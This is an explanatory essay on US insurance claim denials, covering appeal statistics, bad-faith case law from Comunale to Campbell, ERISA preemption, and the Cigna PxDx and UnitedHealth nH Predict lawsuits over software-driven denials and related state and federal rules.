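Plans outside the state systems use a federal process with weaker separation between company and reviewer. The company contracts with at least three review organisations and rotates cases among them. It is not allowed to reward them for supporting denials, and they must decide de novo. But the company chooses which organisations to hire, so a reviewer might worry about losing the contract.

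Federal external reviewers can disregard a biased guideline. They consider the company's criteria only if those are consistent with the plan and the law, and they also consult guidelines from medical societies. A patient could therefore get a denial based on a rule like UBH's overturned, but the company could keep applying the rule to patients who did not ask for a review.

The federal process covers retroactive cancellations of insurance and denials that involve medical judgement, but not disputes over whether someone is eligible for the plan. Neither process applies to disability insurance, so Glenn would still have had to go to court.

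### What appeal figures can prove

Few patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers individual plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of those denials, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. At least 5,881 cases went to external review, but the data are too incomplete to calculate how often patients won.

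Appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

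KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (which serves people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in HealthCare.gov plans. These figures cover only non-urgent requests and weight insurers by enrolment, so the apparent drop in Medicare Advantage from an earlier 80.7 per cent may not be real. Insurers do not have to report which decisions involved software, so the figures mix human and automated work. The federal data do not yet cover employers' plans.

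The 80.7 per cent figure cannot be applied to all Medicare Advantage denials, because appealed denials are not a random sample. Doctors probably appeal when they have a good case, which would make appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the rest. But patients may abandon good cases because they are too ill to appeal or do not know they can. Only 40 per cent of the consumers KFF surveyed in 2023 believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

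The successful appeals amounted to about 9 per cent of all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If each of them corrected an error, and insurers were right about the appeals they rejected, then between 9 and 98 per cent of denials could have been wrongful, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Even 9 per cent may be too high, because some appeals succeed only when the doctor supplies a missing document.

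A high overturn rate can also mean that a safeguard is working. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to review first appeals more carefully, which would help explain why they overturn their own denials more often in Medicare Advantage than in the other two markets.

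Denial rates are poor evidence of bias too. Traditional Medicare, a government programme that makes no profit from refusing care, denied 22.9 per cent of prior authorisation requests in fiscal 2024, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage. But traditional Medicare requires approval for only a few services, and the government chose several of them because their use had risen sharply or because patients often wanted them for cosmetic reasons.

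An independent reviewer could produce a much better estimate by re-deciding a random sample of claims, both approvals and denials, without seeing the first decision. Unum's reassessment came closer to this than ordinary appeals do, because the company wrote to claimants who had never challenged their denials. But only about 27 per cent of the people it contacted took part, and Unum itself made the new decisions.

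## Bad faith: liability for unfair claims handling

An insurer has little to fear from a lawsuit if the worst outcome is paying what it already owed. State law on bad faith can also make it pay compensation for losses its conduct caused and sometimes punitive damages. Courts first imposed this liability on insurers that controlled the defence of a lawsuit against a customer and refused a reasonable settlement (third-party bad faith). They later extended it to insurers that refused to pay a customer's own claim (first-party bad faith).

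### Refusing to settle

A liability policy pays the people a customer injures, up to a limit. It usually lets the insurer run the defence and decide whether to settle, even though the customer may lose far more from the lawsuit than the insurer does.

Percy Sloan drove a truck into Anthony Comunale and his wife in a marked crosswalk. His insurance policy had a limit of $10,000 for each injured person. His insurer, Traders and General, refused to defend him because he did not own the truck. On the second day of the trial, Sloan told Traders that the couple would settle for $4,000. He did not have the money, and he warned that the jury would very probably award more than his policy covered. Traders refused again. Comunale won $25,000 and his wife $1,250.

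Comunale took over Sloan's rights against Traders and sued for the part of his award above the limit. In *Comunale v. Traders & General Ins. Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court of California ruled for him. It reasoned that every contract contains an implied promise not to deprive the other party of the contract's benefits. Settlement is one of the usual ways a liability policy protects a customer, so this promise can oblige an insurer to settle even if the policy does not say so. When deciding whether to settle, the insurer must give the customer's interest "at least as much consideration" as its own. The policy limit capped what Traders had to pay under the contract, not the damages for breaking it. Traders was liable even though it may have had some grounds for thinking the truck was not covered, because an insurer that denies cover takes the risk of being wrong.

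The same court made "equal consideration" fairly exact nine years later. Rosina Crisci owned an apartment building and had $10,000 of liability cover from the Security Insurance Company. A stair gave way under one of her tenants, June DiMare, who fell through up to her waist and hung 15 feet above the ground. DiMare developed a severe psychosis, and she and her husband sued for $400,000. Security's lawyer and its claims manager both thought that, unless they could find evidence of earlier mental illness, a jury would probably blame the fall for the psychosis and award at least $100,000. They searched and found none. Security still offered only $3,000, for the physical injuries. It rejected a settlement of $9,000 even though Crisci offered to pay $2,500 of it herself. The jury awarded the couple $101,000, of which Security paid $10,000.

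In *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co* (1967), the court's test was "whether a prudent insurer without policy limits would have accepted the settlement offer". Security had to decide as if it alone would bear the whole loss. Suppose that the DiMares had a 50 per cent chance of winning $101,000 and would otherwise have got nothing. Leaving out legal costs and Crisci's offer to contribute, the expected costs were:

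| | Security | Crisci | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle for $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Go to trial | $5,000 | $45,500 | $50,500 |

Security did better by going to trial, because the most it could lose under the policy was $10,000. Crisci's contribution would not have changed that, since Security would still have had to pay $6,500 to settle. But an insurer facing the full $101,000 would have settled at once. Paying $9,000 was in Security's own interest only if the chance of losing was above 90 per cent, but it was in the joint interest of Security and Crisci if the chance was above about 9 per cent. When the chance of losing is between those two figures, an insurer that considers only its own money will wrongly refuse to settle.

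The 50 per cent is an assumption, since nobody knew the real odds, although a psychiatrist had told Security that 12 out of 24 psychiatrists could be found to support each side. Security had assumed that the jury would believe all of its psychiatrists and none of DiMare's. The court needed to find only that the company had given Crisci's finances less consideration than its own, not that it had been dishonest. It upheld an award of $91,000, the part of the judgment that Security had not paid, and another $25,000 for mental suffering. Crisci, an immigrant widow of 70, had become destitute and attempted suicide. The court observed that people buy liability insurance partly for peace of mind.

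One of the outside briefs proposed a simpler rule, under which an insurer that turns down any settlement within the limit pays the whole judgment if it loses. The court saw "elementary justice" in this but left the question open. The two rules should lead a careful insurer to the same choices, but they differ in who bears the loss when a reasonable refusal to settle turns out badly. If the chance of losing had been only 5 per cent, the expected joint cost of a trial would have been $5,050, and a prudent insurer would have refused to pay $9,000. Under the court's test, Crisci would have borne the $91,000 above the limit if she had lost anyway. Under the simpler rule, Security would have borne it, and no judge would have had to estimate the odds afterwards, knowing the verdict.

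### Refusing the customer's own claim

Jerome Gruenberg owned the Brass Rail, a restaurant and cocktail lounge in Los Angeles, and had $35,000 of fire insurance from three companies. When the Brass Rail burned in November 1969, he argued at the scene with an arson investigator, who had him arrested. According to his complaint, the insurers' adjuster told an investigator that Gruenberg had too much insurance, and prosecutors charged him with arson. The insurers' lawyers then demanded that he answer questions under oath. They refused his lawyer's request to wait until the criminal case was over, and when he did not appear, the insurers denied the claim. A magistrate dismissed the charges in January for lack of probable cause. Two weeks later Gruenberg offered to answer questions, but the insurers stood by the denial.

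The trial court dismissed Gruenberg's suit, but the Supreme Court of California revived it against the insurers in *Gruenberg v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1973). The court said that the duty to accept reasonable settlements and the duty not to withhold payment unreasonably were "merely two different aspects of the same duty". Even if Gruenberg had breached the policy by not appearing, the insurers still had to deal fairly with him. The court decided only whether his allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether the insurers had plotted against him.

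Gruenberg had also sued the adjusting firm and the law firm. The court rejected those claims because the duty of good faith came from the insurance contract, and neither firm was a party to it. The insurers could still be liable for what the firms did on their behalf. ERISA, by contrast, makes a person a fiduciary to the extent of their discretion, regardless of who signed the contract.

If every refused claim could lead to a suit for bad faith, insurers would have trouble refusing any. *Gruenberg* did little to define which refusals count as bad faith, and the best-known attempt to do so came from Wisconsin. Jacob Anderson and his wife came home in November 1975 to find their walls, furniture and clothes covered in oil and smoke, apparently from the furnace. They put their loss at $4,611.77 and called the adjusters' offers completely unrealistic. Their lawyer sent the adjusters a sworn,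 itemised statement of the loss, but they returned it. The lawyer then sent it to the New York head office of the insurer, Continental, which referred it to a vice-president and then returned it too.

In *Anderson v. Continental Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that to prove bad faith, a customer must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying the claim and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. An insurer may therefore contest any claim that is "fairly debatable" on the facts or the law. But an insurer cannot make a claim debatable by avoiding information about it. Judges can treat reckless indifference to the customer's proof as knowledge, so returning the Andersons' paperwork unread would not have protected Continental.

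The defence resembles deferential review under ERISA, in that a reasonable basis protects the company in both, but under state law it protects the company only from liability for bad faith. An insurer that reads an unclear policy reasonably but wrongly still owes the benefit, because the customer has a separate claim for breach of contract. Under ERISA, if the plan has a discretionary clause, the same reasonable mistake may mean that the claimant gets nothing.

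### Payout targets as evidence

The fairly debatable defence has a weakness when the dispute is over the amount of a claim. Most serious injuries could reasonably be worth a wide range of sums, so an insurer could offer the bottom of the range every time. United Policyholders, a group that speaks for insurance customers, made the related argument that the standard favours insurers in its brief in *Zilisch, Kimberly vs. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (1999).

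Kimberly Zilisch was a passenger in her fiancé's car when a teenage drag-racer hit it. Her fiancé died, and she suffered permanent damage to the nerve that controls one of her eyes. The insurers of the drivers at fault paid her $146,500. Her own State Farm policy covered up to $100,000 more if that did not cover her losses, and she asked for the full amount in December 1991. By late January, two specialists had told State Farm by telephone that the injury was permanent, but State Farm kept waiting for a written report from one of them. In July 1992, its claims representative valued her claim at nothing. The valuation rose to $15,000 to $20,000 in September and $55,000 to $75,000 in October. State Farm offered $55,000, although its own lawyer recommended $75,000. Arbitrators valued her injuries at $387,500, and State Farm then paid the full $100,000.

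Zilisch sued for bad faith and produced evidence that State Farm set arbitrary goals for reducing payouts and tied its claims staff's raises and promotions to meeting them. A jury awarded her $460,000 in compensation and $540,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge set aside the punitive damages. An appeals court then ruled for State Farm. It accepted that the claims practice was "dubious" but thought motives did not matter if the value of the claim was fairly debatable.

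The Arizona Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Zilisch v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance* (2000). An insurer needs a fairly debatable position to avoid liability, but that is not always enough. The insurer must also investigate promptly, evaluate the claim reasonably, and not make low offers or delay in the hope that the customer will accept less. The jury could consider the payout goals, the ten months State Farm took to make an offer, and the rising valuations. The court said that State Farm had received no new information between July and October, which is slightly unfair because a claims superintendent had heard Zilisch testify and seen her injuries in September. But State Farm could have arranged that meeting much earlier. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider the remaining issues.

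Payout goals make it harder to believe that a delay was accidental, especially when the employee responsible would benefit from paying less, though they do not prove that any particular offer was too low. The jury in Zilisch saw evidence of the company's pay rules, which a judge reviewing an ERISA denial deferentially would usually not see.

### Equal consideration and sole interest

In a settlement case, ERISA's duty to act "solely" in participants' interest is stricter than equal consideration. Crisci would have been better off with any settlement within the policy limit, however small the risk of losing at trial, because Security would have paid for it. An insurer that served only her interest would therefore always have settled. Equal consideration lets the insurer consider its own money too, as long as it gives the customer's money the same weight.

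When an insurer decides its own customer's claim, giving both sides' money equal weight cannot determine how much to pay. Every extra dollar for Zilisch cost State Farm a dollar, so under equal weighting every possible offer comes out the same. The insurer has to decide what the policy entitles her to, and equal consideration can only govern how it decides. *Zilisch* describes equal consideration this way, as a matter of honesty, promptness and fair evaluation. ERISA's duty cannot be taken literally here either, or every claimant would win. In practice, it requires applying the plan honestly and ignoring what a denial would save.

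For ordinary claims, then, the two duties are closer than their wording suggests, though their sources differ more. ERISA's duty comes from a statute that makes the administrator a fiduciary, while the duty of equal consideration comes from a contract that gives the insurer control over something the insured needs. The Arizona court said only that insurers have "some duties of a fiduciary nature" and did not require them to give up their own interests.

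### Punitive damages and *Campbell*

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, require more than bad faith. In *Anderson*, the Wisconsin court also required proof of oppression, fraud or malice. It allowed damages for emotional distress only if the distress was severe and the customer had suffered other substantial losses.

The leading case on the size of punitive damages began with a 1981 crash on a two-lane road in Utah. Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans, and an oncoming driver, Todd Ospital, swerved to avoid him, hit another car and died. That car's driver, Robert Slusher, was permanently disabled. Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for the $50,000 limit of Campbell's policy. State Farm refused, ignoring one of its own investigators, and told Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. A jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment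 was $185,849. State Farm's lawyer then suggested that the couple put "for sale signs" on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for what they had gone through in the meantime.

They argued that State Farm had gone to trial because of a national scheme to meet financial goals by capping payouts. A jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million. The Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million, partly because of testimony that State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one case out of 50,000.

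In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the punitive award violated constitutional due process. Judges must consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. The Court declined to fix a maximum ratio but said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be lawful. When the compensation is already large, the limit may be an equal amount. The Court thought punitive damages of about $1 million were probably right for the Campbells.

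The Utah courts had also punished State Farm for how it treated other people, mostly in other states and in other kinds of claim, and the justices ruled this out. Evidence of a company's wider practices can still help show that it acted deliberately, if those practices are connected to the plaintiff's own harm. Zilisch used payout goals to explain how her own claim was handled, which fits within that limit. The Campbells' lawyers had gone further and asked the jury to hold State Farm accountable for its conduct nationwide.

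The Court only briefly addressed the one-in-50,000 argument, saying it had little to do with the Campbells' actual harm. That is true, but the argument was about deterrence. A company that is rarely held liable for a wrong will profit from it unless the penalty is much larger than the harm in the case that reaches court. The Court acknowledged that a higher ratio might be necessary where an injury is hard to detect. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues that a preoccupation with proportionality has led courts and scholars to overlook this other purpose, making companies bear the cost of widespread harms.

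### Why employees lose these remedies

Everate Dedeaux hurt his back at work in Mississippi in 1975. His employer had bought disability insurance from Pilot Life, which stopped his benefits after two years and then restored and stopped them several times over the next three. He sued under state law for the benefits, $250,000 for distress and other harm, and $500,000 in punitive damages. In *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted all of his claims.

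Mississippi's bad-faith law did not fall under ERISA's exception for state insurance regulation, because it applied to breaches of any contract, not just insurance contracts. The Court's more important reason was that Congress had listed the remedies in the statute. A claimant can recover benefits due, have a court declare or enforce her rights, obtain an injunction, or seek the removal of a fiduciary, and the judge may award lawyers' fees. The Court saw this list as a careful balance between fair claims handling and encouraging employers to offer plans. It concluded that the list was exclusive because damages under state law would upset that balance.

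A claimant named Elgin won $18,670.88 in benefits and $920,000 for bad faith from the insurer Great-West, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1989). The trial judge signed the judgment on March 30, 1987. A week later, while Great-West was still asking for a new trial, the Supreme Court decided *Pilot Life*, which put the bad-faith award in jeopardy.

Texas tried another route, a statute requiring health insurers to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna would not pay for it. Davila took a different drug and, he alleged, had a reaction that put him in hospital. After Ruby Calad had surgery, a Cigna nurse refused to approve the longer hospital stay that her doctor recommended. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return. Both sued under the Texas law.

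Davila and Calad lost unanimously in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). The U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA displaces a state claim if the claimant could have sued for the benefit under ERISA and the company broke no independent legal duty. Calling the claim a tort did not change this, nor did arguing that the Texas law regulated insurance. The Court said Davila and Calad could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an urgent order. Those options are of little use to a patient who cannot afford the treatment or is about to leave hospital. A patient who never buys the refused drug has no bill to recover, so the insurer may owe nothing even if the refusal was wrong.

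Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, agreed that precedent required this result but called the regime unjust. She described a "regulatory vacuum" in which ERISA removes nearly all state remedies and supplies few of its own. She hoped that Congress or the Court would let claimants recover their full losses from a fiduciary that breaks its duty, as trust law traditionally did.

An insurer can profit from wrongful denials if losing in court means paying only the benefits owed and the claimant's legal costs. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 claims worth $10,000 each, one claimant in ten sues, and all ten win. The insurer withheld $1 million and must pay back $100,000, which leaves it $900,000 ahead. If it must also pay $40,000 towards each winner's legal costs, it is still $500,000 ahead. In reality some of the ten would lose, particularly under deferential review.

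To remove the profit, each successful claimant would have to receive $100,000, or ten times the benefit. If the benefit were the only compensation, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be nine to one, at the top of the range *Campbell* allows. If only one claimant in a hundred sued, the ratio would have to be 99 to one. So even state law deters wrongful denials only where challenges are fairly common, or where compensation for distress and other losses is large. Assuming that one in ten sues may be optimistic, since patients in HealthCare.gov plans appeal a far smaller share of their denials, though many of those denials are presumably correct.

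None of this proves that insurers deny valid claims on purpose. Many people who decide claims are honest, and a company may fear bad publicity or a regulator's fine, as Unum had reason to. But if those restraints fail to prevent wrongful denials, the threat of a lawsuit for benefits under ERISA does almost nothing to deter them, because ERISA gives claimants a much weaker remedy than bad-faith law does, even though the duty it imposes is stronger on paper.

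### Overpayment, fraud and premiums

The argument against large damages is that they can push insurers to pay invalid claims. Suppose an insurer is sure that a $10,000 claim is invalid but sees a 5 per cent chance that a jury will disagree, find bad faith and award $300,000. The expected cost of refusing is $15,000, so the insurer will pay the claim. Continental made a version of this argument in *Anderson*, warning of extortionate lawsuits. The court also quoted a 1977 article by Thornton and Blaut, who feared that insurers would pay questionable claims and charge all their customers more.

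The court answered with the fairly debatable defence. An insurer that investigates with ordinary care and reasonably doubts a claim can refuse to pay without risking more than the benefit. This answers much of the objection, but juries make mistakes and a trial is expensive even for the winner. *Zilisch* also made the defence less certain, because an insurer with a debatable position can still be liable for how it handled the claim. However, an insurer can control how quickly it investigates and how it pays its staff.

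Fraud raises a similar worry, because an insurer that fears a lawsuit may not look closely at a suspicious claim. In a Wisconsin ruling quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001), the court reasoned that insurers may have trouble telling honest claims from fraudulent ones, so a thorough investigation is not bad faith if their concerns are reasonable. Gruenberg's insurers were entitled to wonder about a fire at a heavily insured restaurant, but he accused them of encouraging a false charge and then using his silence as an excuse not to pay.

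The argument about premiums is harder to assess. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court noted that other customers depend on an insurer's assets for the payment of their own claims, so punitive damages may partly fall on them. The Utah court, by contrast, had said that an insurer that profits from cheating pressures honest competitors to do the same. Both effects are plausible, but neither court measured them, and the Wisconsin court offered no figures for overpayment either. Even if good figures showed that premiums rose after a state adopted bad-faith liability, customers might be paying for invalid claims, or they might be paying the true price of the cover they thought they already had.

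## Rulings and rules on algorithms that decide claims

A patient whose insurer used software to refuse her claim might have any of three complaints. The plan may have promised that a doctor would decide, and no doctor did. The decision may have been wrong. Or the insurer's wish to save money may have influenced it. The first two complaints are separate, because software can correctly refuse a claim that the plan required a doctor to judge, and a doctor can study a file carefully and still be wrong. In the leading cases on claims software, courts have mostly ruled on the first complaint, which is the easiest to settle without reopening the medical evidence.

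### A medical director who pushes the button

Suzanne Kisting-Leung sued Cigna in California in July 2023 after it refused to pay for an ultrasound. Five other patients had joined the suit by the third amended complaint. They objected to a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to the complaint, PxDx picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

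The 1.2-second figure comes from ProPublica's reporting, and no court has yet tested it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using what it called a review process to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to decide whether some services were medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in ordinary usage, but calling it a checklist instead would make little difference, because the patients' plans allegedly said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

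Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 31, 2025). He assumed that Cigna was entitled to deferential review, under which a court accepts any reasonable reading of the plan. Even so, he held that a plan that requires a medical director to decide cannot be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

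That ruling is about what the plan means. Drozd assumed, as a judge must at this stage of a lawsuit, that the complaint's factual allegations were true. The patients still have to prove that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. The ruling also does not settle harder cases, such as a doctor who spends four minutes on a file, sees the software's recommendation and agrees with it. That doctor has done more than push a button, but may not have exercised much independent judgement.

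### The claims that failed against Cigna

Most of the patients' other claims failed. All six had sued for their unpaid benefits, and Drozd dismissed those claims because no patient had identified a plan term that entitled them to the treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but that was a guideline Cigna used to decide insurance claims, not part of her plan.

She and two others also lost their legal claims about PxDx itself. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients had no such letters. They offered no evidence in reply, so the court accepted that PxDx had not decided their insurance claims. The lead plaintiff in the best-known case about PxDx was apparently never subject to it. Drozd gave the patients permission to amend their complaint.

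Randall Rentsch, by contrast, received a letter in 2016 telling him that PxDx had reviewed his insurance claim, according to the complaint. Drozd held that Rentsch had therefore waited too long to sue for benefits or to bring a claim under California's unfair competition law. His claim for breach of fiduciary duty survived, because receiving a letter does not prove that he actually knew about the alleged breach. Cigna later denied having sent the letter.

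Drozd let three patients sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and two of them could also use the California law to rely on an older state rule that only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He held that ERISA did not displace this rule because the rule regulates insurance. It stops Californians from buying a cheaper policy that lets an algorithm or anyone else make the decision. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

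The surviving claims could lead to an order that Cigna change its process. But proving that no doctor decided a patient's claim doesn't prove that a doctor would have approved it. Patients faced a similar problem in *Wit*, where a court banned United Behavioral Health's tainted guidelines but didn't order it to pay for the treatment it had refused to cover.

By August 2026 only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which both sides asked for more time. The April *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to ask to represent a class of patients and scheduled written arguments on that request into February 2027.

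### Predicting how long a patient needs care

Gene Lokken went into hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth, which stopped covering his care that summer. He has since died, and his estate leads a proposed class action over nH Predict, software made by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company. According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, such as time in a nursing facility. The patients allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to end coverage regardless of what their doctors advised, and threatened to fire employees who deviated from it.

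An estimate based on similar patients can be accurate on average and still be wrong about many of them. If patients with a certain fracture stay for 20 days on average, some will be ready to leave after 12, and others will need 35 because of an infection or a second illness. The estimate is useful for planning, but if the insurer turns it into an end date, the patients who recover slowly lose care they need.

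UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Judge John Tunheim wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the company denied using nH Predict at all. By 2026 it had narrowed its denial, saying that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

None of the patients had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. Tunheim excused them from this requirement for two reasons. First, some had gone without care and allegedly grew sicker or died, which later payment could not remedy. Second, the patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came near the last stage, so that no patient could reach a judge.

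Five of the seven claims failed because the Medicare Act displaces state laws that regulate the same subject as Medicare's own standards. The claim for bad faith failed because the court would have had to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable, and Medicare already regulates how insurers make these decisions. The claims under state laws on unfair insurance practices failed for much the same reason. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied promise of good faith survived because the court needed only to ask whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had stated in its documents.

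Employees in ERISA plans cannot sue for bad faith either, because ERISA's remedies are exclusive. Patients under both statutes are left enforcing a promise that a doctor or clinician will decide, which is a fragile protection because the insurer wrote the promise. If UnitedHealth had written in its documents that software might make the decision, the contract claim would probably have failed, even with the same software and denials. Tunheim later confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of those documents.

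Patients have brought a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in Kentucky. It alleges that Humana, a competitor of UnitedHealth, also used nH Predict to cut short its Medicare Advantage members' care after hospital stays. When the suit was filed in December 2023, Humana said publicly that only physician medical directors make its adverse coverage decisions. If both sides have their facts right, and doctors sign every denial but follow the software's estimate, the case will depend on whether those denials count as the doctors' own decisions.

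### Design goals, but not source code

The patients in *Lokken* have obtained a broad right to UnitedHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth wanted discovery to start with only the named patients and whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, then ruled on the patients' requests one by one in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9.

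| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether it was meant to supplant doctors | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| Savings on post-hospital care that it projected when it bought naviHealth | The revenue and profits of its businesses generally |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
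| Its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

A claimant under ERISA who faces deferential review normally gets little beyond her own claim file. The *Lokken* patients will see how UnitedHealth expected to save money and how it treated its staff, even though their remaining claims are for breach of contract. The court considered this evidence relevant to what the company did with nH Predict. If staff were punished for departing from the tool's estimate, it is harder to believe that they were free to decide.

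The court also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to look at documents from before and after the change, as the court ordered, but it does not prove that the software was the cause, because the company may have changed its policies or staff at the same time.

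Withholding the code protects trade secrets and is sensible if the only dispute is who made the decisions. But it would seriously hinder finding out whether the estimates were accurate. A memo can show an expert that managers wanted shorter stays, but not whether the software underestimated the needs of patients with, say, dementia.

Nobody has yet proved the main allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on September 1, 2026, a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the patients until October 14 to name their experts. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can bar a suit that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The patients had opposed the amendment in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) because it came more than a year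 after the deadline. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, still denied nearly everything and noted that the court had not certified a class.

### What a 90 per cent reversal rate measures

The patients in *Lokken* allege that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, and they use this to argue that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate. This is the most widely repeated number in the case, and some accounts report it as a 90 per cent error rate. However, it cannot show how many of the denials that were not appealed were wrong.

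KFF's appeal figures have the same limit, which matters more when fewer patients appeal. A version of the complaint against Cigna, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals, the reversal rate is 90 per cent. Even if every reversal corrected an error, anywhere from 0.18 per cent to almost 100 per cent of all denials could have been wrong.

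The patients' other allegations make the figure harder to interpret. If UnitedHealth issues a new denial after every successful appeal, one patient who wins four times adds four reversals. If it pays claims near the end of the process to keep them from reaching a judge, some reversals reflect its legal tactics rather than a new view of the patient's needs. UnitedHealth also says the figure appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, it includes insurers that may never have used nH Predict.

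The number would still be useful as a warning. An insurer that loses nine out of ten appeals has a strong reason to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, and not doing so would look bad. That bears on what UnitedHealth should have investigated, but it doesn't show how often its software was wrong.

### State and federal rules on automated denials

California already required a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds rules for software. An insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators may inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

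Other states acted in 2025. Texas barred companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona instead requires a medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The Arizona rule better addresses a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests, but it is harder to enforce because a regulator has to work out how the doctor reached the decision. The time spent on each file and the share of recommendations the doctor rejects would be useful evidence.

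Under *Lokken*, state rules like these probably cannot govern Medicare Advantage denials, because federal standards cover the same subject. The federal standards are fairly similar and require insurers to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance to insurers that applied these standards to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, UnitedHealth did end care that way. The guidance does not give patients a way to sue, so the *Lokken* patients have to rely on UnitedHealth's documents.

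Most of these rules restrict denials and let software approve claims freely, which is reasonable because patients rarely need protection from an approval. But they also allow a system like EviCore's, in which a doctor makes every denial, as required, while the company can change the number of denials by adjusting a threshold.

### How accurately language models decide claims

PxDx and nH Predict each do one narrow task, but a large language model can read a whole file and decide the claim. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark released in October by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, measures how well six models do this, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It contains 3,780 invented claims for car, property and health insurance. Claims experts helped write the rules that determine whether each claim is payable and for how much.

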